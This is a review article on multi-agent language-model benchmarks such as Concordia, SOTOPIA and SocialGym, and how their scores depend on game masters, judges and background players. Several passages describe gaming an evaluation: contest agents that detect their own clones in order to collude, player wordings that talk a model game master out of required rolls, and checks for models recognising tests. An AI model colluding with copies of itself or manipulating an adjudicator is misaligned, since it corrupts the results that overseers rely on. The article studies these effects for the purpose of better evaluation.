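# Multi-agent simulations of language models as evaluation benchmarks: comparability, control and what they measure

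## What a benchmark built from interacting language models is

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. For language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the usual benchmark is a list of questions with known answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model scores a point for each answer that exactly matches the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts of a benchmark: a phenomenon that the designers want to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it (the word problems) and a metric (exact matches).

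A newer kind of benchmark puts the model in a social situation instead, such as selling something or agreeing with friends on a pub. The other characters are also language models. Another language model often narrates the world, and one more may grade the result.

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes a simple example in which a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's private goal is to get it for $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so no price satisfies both. The seller's reply depends on what the buyer says first, so nobody can write an answer key in advance, and two models playing the buyer will soon be in different conversations.

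*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls a test interactive only if what a system meets next depends at least partly on what it did before, and if that dependence matters to the verdict. By this definition, a short exchange can be interactive, even though an interview with twenty scripted questions is not.

Interactive tests, in the wide sense that includes agents browsing websites or editing code, are quickly becoming more common. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update a benchmark. Between January–August 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share involving interaction rose from 9.5% to 28.2%, and the share using a language model for scoring rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. A language model assigned these labels and Wang did not measure its accuracy, though both rises would still hold with an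 error rate of 5%. About 95% of the 2026 papers also had a fixed collection of questions, tasks or starting states, so a benchmark can be both fixed and interactive. In the chair sale, for example, the chair, the asking price and the private goals are the same for every buyer, and only what happens after that can vary.

### Where the design comes from

The basic design predates chatbots and was built for reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). The agents in that study did not use language. Testing such programs on unfamiliar problems took a lot of work, because each new test environment amounted to a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues noticed that tests with several players could be made with less work. One agent's behaviour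 is part of another agent's environment, so changing the other players creates a new test.

Melting Pot defines a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate is the world and its rules, called the environment here. The background population is the set of players that the designers supply, and the focal agents are the ones under test. Developers could train their agents freely in the environments, but the agents never met the background populations until the test. The designers built over 80 scenarios and found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained on their own reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the target "social generalization", meaning competence in unfamiliar social situations, with both familiar and unfamiliar players.

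In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model a record of its experiences, a way to retrieve the relevant ones and a procedure for reflecting on them. They then placed the resulting characters in a game world resembling *The Sims* and asked whether they behaved believably, which is a different question from which of two systems is better.

SOTOPIA tests language models through role-play. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, which Zhou and colleagues combined into 450 tasks. In each task, two agents alternate for at most 20 turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, gesture, act or leave. GPT-4 then scores each agent on seven dimensions, including whether it reached its goal, whether it kept its secrets and how its relationship with the other agent changed.

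Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind, followed in December 2023. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) took its memory design from Park's work and its narrator from *Dungeons & Dragons*. Several of them had built Melting Pot. A year later, the 2024 Concordia Contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, combined the two lines of work. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest in detail. Every entry ran on a small model of that year, so the scores don't show what current models can do, but the published protocol is still very useful for seeing how such a benchmark works.

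### One turn of a Concordia simulation

An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the code that gives it memory, instructions and a way to act. The game master is the component, often a language model itself, that determines what happens after agents act and sends them their observations.

One of the contest's environments is a fruit market. Smith and colleagues print lines from a run in which an agent plays Maeve Parsnipvale, a merchant trying to sell bruised apples to a character called Linnea. The turn below takes one of those lines and adds the steps around it, following the scheme in Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023).

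The turn starts when the game master sends Maeve's agent a short text observation, for instance that Linnea has offered one coin per apple. The agent adds it to its long-term memory.

Next the agent states an intention. Its whole memory would not fit into one prompt, so a handful of modules called components each condense one subject, such as Maeve's identity, her plan or her finances, into a sentence or two. The scaffold strings these together and asks the model what Maeve would do next. In symbols,

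a ~ p( · | f(z) )

where z stands for the current text of the components, f for the code that arranges it into a prompt, p for the language model and a for the resulting action. The sign ~ means that a is a random draw: the same prompt can produce a different action next time. In the printed run the action was a counteroffer of a coin and a quarter.

So far nothing has happened in the simulated world, because an action is only an attempt. The game master takes it, together with its own record of the state of the world, and generates an event statement:

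e ~ p( · | f′(z′), a )

The primes mark the game master's own components and prompt. In an example from Vezhnevets and colleagues, the input is "Bob calls Alice" and the resulting event is that Bob called but Alice did not respond. Some of the game master's components are ordinary code. Money, goods, votes and anything else the designers want to track exactly can be "grounded variables", and if an agent tries to spend coins it does not have, the code can block the payment.

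Finally, the game master updates its record and writes new observations only for the characters who noticed the event. Then the next character acts. The software shuffles the order of turns.

In this scheme, one offer for an apple takes three calls to a language model (more if the components also call one), and the game master makes two of them. Designers differ in how much freedom they give the game master. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a Concordia study of simulated government institutions, the game master only reacts. It passes on messages, resolves outcomes and keeps the shared record, and it intervenes only to stop one agent from forcing another to act. A game master for an adventure story would have far more freedom.

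### What a score depends on

Smith and colleagues write the score of an agent as s(G, π). The letter π is the focal agent and G is the scenario, which has three parts:

G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩

E is the environment, ρ the strategy of the background population and m the focal agent's role. In the contest, this role was either resident or visitor. A resident's strategy controls most of the players, with background players in the minority, while a visitor is a single player who joins a majority of background players. The focal agent also has two parts, written as π = LLM(f(o)), where the scaffold f prepares an observation o for the model.

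The short formula leaves the game master, the judge and chance implicit. A judge is a language model that scores a finished interaction, as GPT-4 does in SOTOPIA. (Some benchmarks need no judge, because code can count the coins.) With everything written out, the score of a single run is

s = J( T(π, E, ρ, m, g, ε) )

where g is the game master, ε stands for all the random draws, T is the transcript that results and J is the judge or other scoring rule. A judge may add randomness of its own. Designers then average s over many runs and scenarios and publish the average next to the agent's name, as if it were a property of π. It can serve as one for a comparison if the other terms are the same for every agent. Whether it says anything about life outside the benchmark depends on whether those terms resemble the conditions in which someone would use the agent.

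Changing only the background population can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose an apple costs the seller one coin. Agent A refuses to sell for less than three coins, while agent B always asks for two. A earns two coins from a buyer willing to pay three and nothing from a buyer who stops at two, while B earns one coin from either. A's average is therefore twice the share of buyers willing to pay three, which puts A ahead of B if those buyers are more than half the population and behind if they are less than half.

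Better design cannot remove this dependence on the population of agents. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, covers general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. These games have no independent standard of performance, so performance is defined only relative to a population of agents. One of *CoopEval*'s measures assumes an even mix of the models it tests, which is one reasonable choice of ρ.

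### Evaluation, storytelling and social modelling

People use the same software for purposes that have little to do with benchmarks. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) sorts the users of such simulations into three types, adapted from an essay by the game designer Ron Edwards about why people play tabletop role-playing games. The Evaluationist wants to find out which AI system is better and needs a fair contest. The Dramatist wants a good story. The Simulationist wants a model of a real social process that is accurate enough to learn from.

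They claim that one scenario cannot serve all three equally well, because each requires the same components to be set up differently. A game master that resolves events for the sake of the plot will sometimes break the physical consistency that a Simulationist relies on. They also suggest that a storyteller might give the villain advance knowledge of the third act. This heightens the tension, but it would be cheating in a contest between two agents. The limit applies to the scenario, not the software. A game engine can produce a shooter or a puzzle game, but a single game designed to be everything would probably fail.

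The argument rests on examples and analogy, as the paper doesn't build one scenario three ways and measure the loss. It is convincing about stories, but evaluation and social modelling are harder to separate. A bargaining test whose buyers behave unlike real ones might be fair and still worth very little. Xuan and colleagues treat this as a trade-off with no universal best point. Controlled simulators make runs easier to repeat and compare, but they may reward agents for exploiting quirks of the simulator, while realistic ones are expensive and noisy. The Evaluationist therefore needs some of the Simulationist's realism, and it is disputed whether language models can supply it by imitating people.

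### Comparability, control and construct validity

Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) sum up what an evaluation needs as "comparability and control". Two scores are comparable when a difference between them can come only from the agents or from chance. If one team's merchant met generous buyers and another team's met stubborn ones, the gap in profits doesn't show which merchant bargains better. Xuan and colleagues list what has to match, including the starting state, the allowed actions, the other parties' behaviour and the stopping rule. They warn that later work may seem to use the same benchmark while measuring a different interaction.

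Control is the designers' ability to keep a condition fixed, or to change it and nothing else. Suppose they run the apple sale twice and lower only the buyer's top price, from three coins to two. If the game master adds a rainstorm in the second run and the market empties, they have lost control of the comparison. It no longer has protocol isolation, which requires that the two arms differ only in the thing being tested. Designers can get closer to protocol isolation by using scenes. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), which recreates psychology experiments in Concordia, each scene fixes the location, the available characters and the events of one phase, but not what the agents write.

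A benchmark can have both of these qualities and still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists call an ability such as negotiation a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure a construct directly, the way they can measure height. Construct validity, a notion that dates to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955, is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is named after. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

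A metric that counts agreements would give the same score to a skilful sale and a sale at a loss. Smith and colleagues had a language model describe each agent's bargaining style, and it wrote that Maeve had balanced assertiveness and flexibility and reached a "pragmatic agreement". But Maeve had told Linnea that the apples cost her two coins each, then offered them for one and a quarter. This may have been skilful selling if the agent was bluffing about the cost, but if it was telling the truth, it was negotiating a loss for itself.

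## Designing scenarios that call for the ability being tested

Maeve's apple sale doesn't distinguish a good bargainer from a bad one, because both could have reached the same deal. A designer can avoid this problem by first defining the ability, then building a situation in which an agent that lacks it will score badly. The Concordia Contest tried to do this for cooperation.

### From a definition to a game

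Smith and colleagues start from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For cooperative intelligence, they add that the agent must do this with a wide range of other players, and they count only goals it reaches through mutual gains, which leave both it and the others better off. Cheating a partner doesn't qualify, even if the agent gains from it, and neither does giving everything away.

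The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI, organised the contest with Google DeepMind and several universities. The contest's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, gives a slightly different definition: an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". The difference matters when a deal harms someone outside it. For example, two merchants who agree to fix prices both gain, but their customers pay more.

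The formal model of an environment is a partially observable stochastic game without rewards:

E = ⟨S, O, A, p⟩

In the fruit market, S is the set of all possible states, including who holds which coins and apples and what everyone has said. A contains every combination of actions that the players could attempt together, and O every combination of observations they could receive. The last part, p, is a rule that takes the current state and the players' actions and returns probabilities for what comes next:

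p : S × A → Δ(S × O)

The symbol Δ means a probability distribution, here over the next state and what each player observes of it. These probabilities make the game stochastic. The game is also partially observable, because a merchant cannot see some parts of the state, such as the highest price a buyer would pay. In Concordia, the game master fills the role of p by determining the next state and what each player observes.

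A standard model of this kind includes a reward function, which assigns points to each player as the game proceeds. Smith and colleagues leave it out and add scoring after combining the environment with a background population. The mathematics then does not guarantee that cooperating improves an agent's score, so the designers have to ensure that it does.

### Making cooperation pay

Smith and colleagues call a scenario "cooperation-eliciting" when the focal agent performs well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. To build one, they divide the players' strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative, following the economist Thomas Schelling, who reduced complicated group situations to binary choices. They then write background players that resemble familiar human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn people and people who cooperate as long as others do.

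A hypothetical strike shows how easily the condition can fail. Each morning, the focal agent and four other workers choose between striking and working. Working earns 2 coins and striking earns nothing. If at least four of the five strike, the boss gives all five an extra 6 coins, including anyone who worked.

| Other workers on strike | Focal agent strikes | Focal agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 coins | 2 coins |
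| 3 | 6 coins | 2 coins |
| 4 | 6 coins | 8 coins |

If three of the background workers always strike and the fourth never does, the focal agent's choice decides the outcome. It earns 6 coins by joining the strike and 2 by staying at work, and everyone else is also better off if it joins, so the condition holds.

If another loyal striker replaces the fourth worker, the strike succeeds without the focal agent, which earns 8 coins by going to work and only 6 by joining. The extra cooperative colleague makes free-riding the best strategy, even though the environment and the payoffs haven't changed.

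The scoring determines whether this ruins the test. The general protocol proposes scoring the focal agent by the proportion of players who cooperate, so the free-rider still scores lower, because four of the five players cooperate instead of all five. The contest used each agent's own returns as a stand-in for cooperation, which is safe only while the condition holds. In the second version of the strike, that measure would rank the free-rider as the better cooperator.

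Repeating the game can fix most of this problem. Suppose the strike lasts ten days, and the four background workers strike on the first day and then continue only if everyone struck the day before. An agent that always strikes earns 60 coins. An agent that free-rides on the first day earns 8 coins that day and 2 on each of the other nine, or 26 in total. An agent can still gain by defecting at the end, because striking for nine days and working on the tenth earns 62. Smith and colleagues allow for such exceptions by writing that defection "typically" reduced an agent's performance. A designer could remove this incentive by hiding the date of the last day.

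Haggling is a more awkward case because profit measures two abilities together, reaching an agreement and taking a large share of it, and only the first is cooperation. An agent needs a deal to score at all, but every further coin for the seller comes from the buyer. The lowest price the seller can accept must also be below the highest the buyer can pay, since otherwise no deal benefits both. The antique chair scenario in SOTOPIA does not meet this condition.

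### The five environments

The contest had five environments. While designing them, the organisers tagged each with the abilities they thought it would require.

| Environment | What the players do | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants discuss strategy, then commit to choices in a series of small games | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
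| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up together, and a pub may close unexpectedly | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over fruit for several rounds | negotiation, calculation |
| Labour Collective Action | Workers decide day by day whether to strike, with an organiser and a boss among the characters | discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
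| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers on side | negotiation, persuasion |

Smith and colleagues finished the tagging before the competition began, so the tags are a prediction of what would be difficult. The prediction is fairly coarse, because four of the five environments are tagged for persuasion, while only the pub environment is tagged for coordination, hidden information and social networks. If agents do badly there, readers cannot tell from the tags which of the three caused it, or whether choosing pubs is hard for some other reason.

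The designers made several versions of each environment by varying the time, the place and the number of players. They also gave each character a life history, with memories, personality traits and a social position. The same code had to work for a village elder and a striking worker, so contestants couldn't write an agent for one particular merchant.

### Held-out scenarios and the drop in scores

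Contestants had to design an agent without knowing who it would be or whom it would meet. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's place in it.

In the development phase, from 15 September to 15 November 2024, entrants could test their agents on public scenarios. They could submit once every 24 hours and received an automated score, which appeared on a public leaderboard but did not count towards the final ranking. The evaluation phase used 14 held-out scenarios with new background players. Agents could not consult outside tools or data. The organisers gave every entry the same small model and limited the number of model calls per step.

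According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support, but 14 of the 20 teams that answered a survey felt held back by a lack of computing resources.

The held-out scenarios were new but came from the same five environments, so a team could prepare for strikes in general, though not for the one its agent would face. Contestants also knew the protocol, including that an agent would sometimes play alongside copies of itself, and at least two teams tried to use this. The agent Secret AIgent had a mechanism for detecting its clones and cooperating with them, and Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy when it found them. They came only 20th and 23rd in the main ranking of 26 agents, but keeping the scenarios secret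 does not prevent such tactics.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in development than in evaluation. Smith and colleagues give no figures for the drop, but suggest that teams may have overfitted by tuning their agents to the public scenarios rather than to cooperation in general. This is plausible, because teams watched the leaderboard closely and adjusted their agents to match what seemed to be working. Teams also guessed at rivals' methods from the names of the rivals' agents, and a few disguised their agents' names in response.

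But the same drop could have happened without any overfitting to the scenarios' content. The 878 attempts come to about 35 for each team that finished, although teams that dropped out must have made some of them. If a team had tested 35 equally good versions of an agent, luck alone would put the best score about two standard deviations above the average, and that advantage would disappear on a fresh test. The public scenarios also had cooperative background players, while some of the held-out ones had uncooperative players to test whether an agent could avoid being exploited. Participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted their baselines.

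Researchers could help separate these explanations by running the final agents on the old scenarios with the new players, and on the new scenarios with the old players. Without those runs, the drop is weak evidence of overfitting, though it is still a good reason to distrust a development score.

In scenarios with uncooperative players, there may be no mutual gain to find, and the right response may be to refuse. An average over all 14 scenarios therefore mixes two useful abilities, cooperating and recognising when not to, and readers cannot tell from it which one an agent has.

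A scenario is also no longer held out once it is published. Smith and colleagues released the contest's code and scenarios so that others could check the results. Developers can now tune agents to the 14 previously held-out scenarios, and newer models may have been trained on them, so a new edition would need new scenarios. The contest also ran on version 1.8.9 of the library, and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the release of version 2.0 in 2025. There seems to have been no second Concordia contest and no published rerun on 2026 models.

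### Narrow games and open-ended situations

A much simpler design leaves out the pubs and villages and just tells the model the payoffs, as *CoopEval* does. In its public goods game, three players choose between actions called A0 and A1, and the prompt states the payoffs as formulas. If k players choose A0, each of them receives 1.5k/3 points, and anyone who chooses A1 receives one point more than that. Each player therefore gets 1.5 points if all three choose A0 and 1 point if all three choose A1, but a player who switches to A1 while the other two stay with A0 gets 2 points.

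A game like this is useful because the designer knows exactly what the players are trading off. No game master can change the payoffs by accident, and there is no story to misread. The game would not count as cooperation-eliciting if played once, since A1 always has the higher payoff. *CoopEval* studies what can sustain cooperation despite this.

A language model may behave quite differently when a game is presented without a story. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One of its 490 versions of the game casts the model as a defence minister who must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing ahead with them. Each model played both sides. Given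 the stories, both sides cooperated in 47% of cases. Given only the payoffs, the models chose defection, the self-interested equilibrium, 91% of the time on average.

In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, where a clash is the worst outcome for both players, adding the numbers to the story made the models reach the outcome with the highest total payoff less often, by 10.6 percentage points on average. The fall was between 15 and 30 points for some models, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o barely changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast reached that outcome more often. A ranking based on bare payoffs could therefore differ from one based on stories, even though the underlying game is the same.

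The size of the payoffs in a game can affect how models play it. In standard theory, multiplying every payoff by ten leaves a game unchanged, because the players' preferences between outcomes stay the same. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a study of 12,000 pairs of players and prompts in five languages, found that such rescaling changed how much the models cooperated, by amounts that depended on the model and the language. It recommends that researchers routinely report how sensitive their results are to scale.

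The right version of a dilemma depends on the use. A pricing program may receive little more than numbers, while an assistant negotiating a lease will receive emails. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) argues that results from simple prisoner's dilemmas take more effort to generalise to the second kind of use. The paper examines a benchmark built on scoreable games, a format for teaching negotiation in which several parties talk in rounds.

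In open-ended situations, the event of interest may never happen. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a household of five and wrote 32 criteria for its members' behaviour, such as whether they kept promises or handled conflict well. A language model that read the finished logs had enough evidence to reach a verdict in only 56% of cases. For conflict the figure was 19%, because in most runs nobody had insulted anyone or broken a promise.

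They put the judge in the house as a member of the family, where it could start the argument itself. It then reached a verdict in 92% of cases, including all of those about conflict, and its agreement with human labels rose from 33% to 70%. However, this method has a serious drawback for comparing agents, because the judge adapts its provocations to each character and two agents may face quite different arguments.

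The contest's environments fall between these extremes. The workers can say whatever they like to each other, but the question of whether to strike will come up every day. Fixing the decision and its consequences while leaving the conversation open looks like the better compromise for ranking agents. Ryu and colleagues' method is more useful to a game studio that wants to find out what is wrong with one character.

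### Scenarios written by a language model

Language models can write many more scenarios than a contest's organisers can, and can replace scenarios that become public. But the story a model writes may not contain the game the designer asked for.

Early attempts to produce such scenarios went badly. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) asked crowdworkers and a GPT-3 model to write prisoner's dilemmas. Numerical payoffs proved hard to work with, so the researchers broke the game down into three properties and asked for an explanation of each: both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and the advantage from defecting comes at the other's expense. Only 34% of the model's 400 attempts passed review by crowdworkers. The researchers kept 58% of the human-written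 scenarios after editing them by hand. Checking the scenarios was at least as hard as writing them. In the worst case, 85% of the faulty prisoner's dilemmas were accepted (the false positive rate).

Three years later, Cobben and colleagues built a whole benchmark this way. They started with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved several parties with interacting choices and matched them to six classic games, which gave 1,816 combinations. The model then wrote a scenario for each combination, with a numerical payoff for every outcome, and graded the scenarios for realism and fit with the intended game; 1,535 passed.

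A program then compared the payoffs with the definition of each game. For the prisoner's dilemma, this is

T > R > P > S

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. All but five of the 1,535 scenarios had the right order.

This is a large improvement on 2023, but it only shows that the numbers are right. In the main test the models see the story without the numbers, so a reader needs to be able to work out the order of the numbers from the text. There is less evidence that readers can do this. Two people classified 30 of the scenarios, about 2% of the total, and gave the same answer for 26. This measures how often they agreed with each other, which is not quite the same as whether the stories convey the intended game.

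Because GPT-5.1 chose the games, wrote the stories and graded them, a mistake in how it interprets some kind of conflict can pass through all three stages. GPT-5.1 was also one of the 15 models tested. Its score of 0.64 was close to the average of 0.61, which doesn't suggest that it gained a large advantage from this dual role, but a proper check would need scenarios from a different writer.

The order in which a generated scenario lists its options can also give away the answer. In the coordination game, two players who cannot communicate must choose the same option. Many models picked the first one listed, which works if both players see the options in the same order. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, success fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. They also looked for signs that the models had recognised the scenarios as tests, and found them in 0.34% of the written reasoning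 they sampled. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

The clearest benefit of model-written scenarios is breadth. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe social situations along six dimensions, including how many people are involved, whether their interests conflict and how formal the situation is. For each scenario, they randomly chose one category from each dimension and gave a Qwen model these categories and ten random keywords to write from. Automatic filters and a manual review left 5,702 scenarios. Human annotators compared the replies of 15 models, and the ranking changed with the type of situation. The Concordia Contest's final ranking rests on five types, so a different five could have produced a different winner.

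## Deciding what happens in the simulation and scoring it

In the contest's State Formation environment, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. Suppose the focal agent plays an elder of one village and writes, "I try to persuade the other elder to join us." The benchmark then needs a way to decide whether the other elder agrees and a way to turn the result into points. Designers can use ordinary code for both, language models for both, or a combination of the two.

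### Rules in code

A simulation governed entirely by code needs a fixed list of moves. *MicroVerse* (2026), a survival simulation in which agents die when their water runs out, has eight: move, wait, consume, scavenge, trade, talk, attack and signal. Persuading isn't one of them, so an agent can talk to another agent but can't make it agree. In a village version, the other elder would be an agent too. It would read the message and choose "sign" or "refuse", and the code would record the choice. The designer would then learn whether the agent's words changed another player's decision, without anyone having to rate them.

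The drawback is that designers have to anticipate what agents might do. If no rule covers marriages, an agent's offer of a marriage between the two families has no effect. Agents must also reply in the right format and on time. In *MicroVerse*, a late reply counts as waiting, so a slow model can look passive.

Rules can also distort a result without anyone noticing. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of settling conflicts between moves. In one test, six scripted agents had to get through a doorway. When the rule was to reject every agent that wanted the same square, 31.25% of the agents reached their goals in time, compared with 90.28% when a random draw gave one agent priority. Someone reading benchmark scores could easily mistake this difference for a difference in coordination. Another rule carried out the moves one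 at a time, and the same six moves led to as many as six different final positions, depending on their order.

The choice of rule matters only if agents collide. In 30 archived runs with language model agents, Chen, Ye and colleagues found no valid competition for a square in the steps they could reconstruct, and all five rules produced identical positions. Designers can check their own logs for collisions before worrying about the rule.

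### A model narrates and code keeps the accounts

Concordia lets designers mix the two. Vezhnevets and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a newer version than the contest's, in which a single component of the game master can combine Python code with calls to a language model. Before the game master responds, its context components run. One might look up how much grain a village has, while another prompts a model to estimate how the villages feel about each other. A single acting component combines these outputs into a response, and the other components can then update their records. A designer can replace one component and keep the rest, for instance to calculate the amount of grain with arithmetic instead of using a model's estimate.

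In the village, the model might write that the other elder listens, softens and asks for a guarantee. The code stores the treaty as true or false and the grain as a number. It matters what can change the treaty from false to true. The elder's own agent could choose whether to sign. Or a model could read the narration and judge whether the elder agreed, and the code would store that judgment. The record looks equally exact either way, but in the second case a model's interpretation decides the outcome.

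This arrangement can test free conversation with countable consequences, but it is harder to replay than a game in code. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a simulated world in which a model narrates while stored data track the player's location, health, gold and possessions. Reproducing one of its runs requires a recording of every request to the model and every response. The narration can also become inconsistent about details that the stored data don't cover. If the narrator says an elder has pledged twenty archers but no variable records archers, they may be missing from the next battle.

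Researchers can measure how well models predict the consequences of an action when a working program supplies the correct answer. *EnvSimBench* (2026) and *From Word to World* (2025) both take this approach. In *From Word to World*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state of a text-based science environment with 56.83% accuracy, and with 73.08% after seeing three examples. Those figures are a year old, and today's models may do much better. Open models trained on records of that environment reached 98%. This method can't check a prediction about whether an elder would be persuaded, because no program contains the correct answer.

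A model that enforces rules must also recognise when a rule applies. The most direct test of this comes from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop horror game, players must roll dice when they attempt something risky, and the game master decides which actions qualify. Three language models wrote 5,376 player statements, which experienced players checked. Each action came in four wordings:

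| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain | The player tries to climb a wall |
| Authority | The player claims to be an expert climber |
| Pseudo-logic | The player argues that rough bricks make the climb easy |
| Omission | The player leaves out the danger and announces success |

The 22 models tested as game masters skipped 9.26% of the required rolls on average. GPT-5.4 made the wrong decision for 8.33% of the plain statements and 43.14% of the pseudo-logical ones, always by letting the player succeed without a roll. Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong in 3.11% of all cases. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, although GPT-5.5 did better than both.

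In a benchmark, this weakness would reward an agent for persuading the game master instead of the elder. Two agents could attempt the same thing, and the one with the better excuse would succeed automatically. Chen, Shen and colleagues tested models released up to June 2026 on single decisions, not whole simulations, so the size of the effect on a ranking is unknown. They also left out the game's Persuade skill because human game masters differ too much in how they handle it, so the best available test doesn't cover cases like the village elder.

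### A model decides the events and the score

In the contest, a model's interpretation could affect the result at two points. The game master turned the agents' attempts into events, and then what Smith and colleagues call a "language model-based reward model" scored each agent on those events. Each environment had its own scoring method.

If the game master writes that the elder "is moved by the speech and promises to consider an alliance", the reward model has to score that promise. It could reasonably count the promise as a partial success or as a polite refusal, so the same story could give the agent different scores.

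Smith and colleagues then rescaled the raw scores:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

where x is the raw score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in that scenario. They replaced any score of minus infinity with the minimum. The average agent scored 0.426 on the resulting scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes different environments easier to compare, but it can't correct a misreading. If the reward model counts a vague promise as a treaty, the error is still there afterwards.

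The paper describes the reward step only briefly and doesn't report how often it matched a human reading. It also doesn't separate points based on counting coins or votes from points based on interpreting a story. The contest's code is public, so someone could still check both.

Leaving everything to models lets designers test behaviour for which nobody knows how to write rules. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from 222 points in classic books and has a model continue the story for up to 20 scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the results on 20 metrics, including things code can't easily check, such as whether characters keep their speaking style and whether scenes follow from one another.

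But the comparison between models does not keep the simulated world the same. Except for the models that Zong and colleagues trained and some role-play systems, each model both plays the characters and runs the world, so GPT-5.3's characters act in a world run by GPT-5.3. One metric measures how well characters respond to their surroundings, which must depend partly on how well the model has described those surroundings. A fairer test of the characters would use the same model to run the world for all of them.

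Judges can also be too noisy to distinguish between systems. A pilot for *Orchestrated Reality* compared the full system with two simpler ones on one to three scenes. The judge's scores varied so much that the paper reports no effect size.

### SocialGym and its comparison with a judge

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, avoid these problems by using games whose rules determine the result. SocialGym has 22 games in five families:

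| Family | Number of games | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Economic | 4 | Bargaining over a shared pot |
| Bluffing | 4 | Liar's Dice |
| Hidden-role | 6 | Werewolves, in which villagers try to identify secret enemies |
| Social strategy | 2 | Survivor, in which a jury votes in the final |

Ten models played 4,588 complete games (episodes), each taking every role against the others. They ranged from GPT-5-mini to an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the scores do not describe the best current systems. A program controls the phases of each game, checks the moves and computes the result. The nearest equivalent to persuading the elder is winning over the jury in Survivor, where an eloquent speech counts only if the jurors vote for the speaker.

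Rules can also measure behavior. In Chameleon, most players know a secret word and must give clues that prove they know it, without revealing it to the one player who doesn't. GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but it named the word in the later discussion in 96% of its games. Counting these games doesn't require judging whether the model was discreet.

Rule-based scoring still requires a person to decide what counts as success. In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants try to smuggle goods past a sheriff, who can inspect a bag or accept a bribe. Sheriffs earned an average of 3.96 gold from bribes and 3.16 from inspections. But the game ranks players by gold, and a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff. GPT-5-mini often took the bribe. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and finished first in this game, despite being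 last overall. A designer who scored the sheriff's own earnings could get a different ranking from the same moves. SocialGym's competitive score rewards coming out ahead of the other player, whereas the Concordia Contest tested for mutual gains.

He and colleagues also checked how well a judge would have identified the more successful players. The judge, another model called Qwen3.8-27B, used the transcripts to score every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. They then took the 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same competitive game with different results. A pair counted as 1 if the judge gave the more successful player the higher average score, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

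| Judge's score | Average agreement with the game | Rank correlation across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| All seven dimensions | 92.5% | 0.98 |
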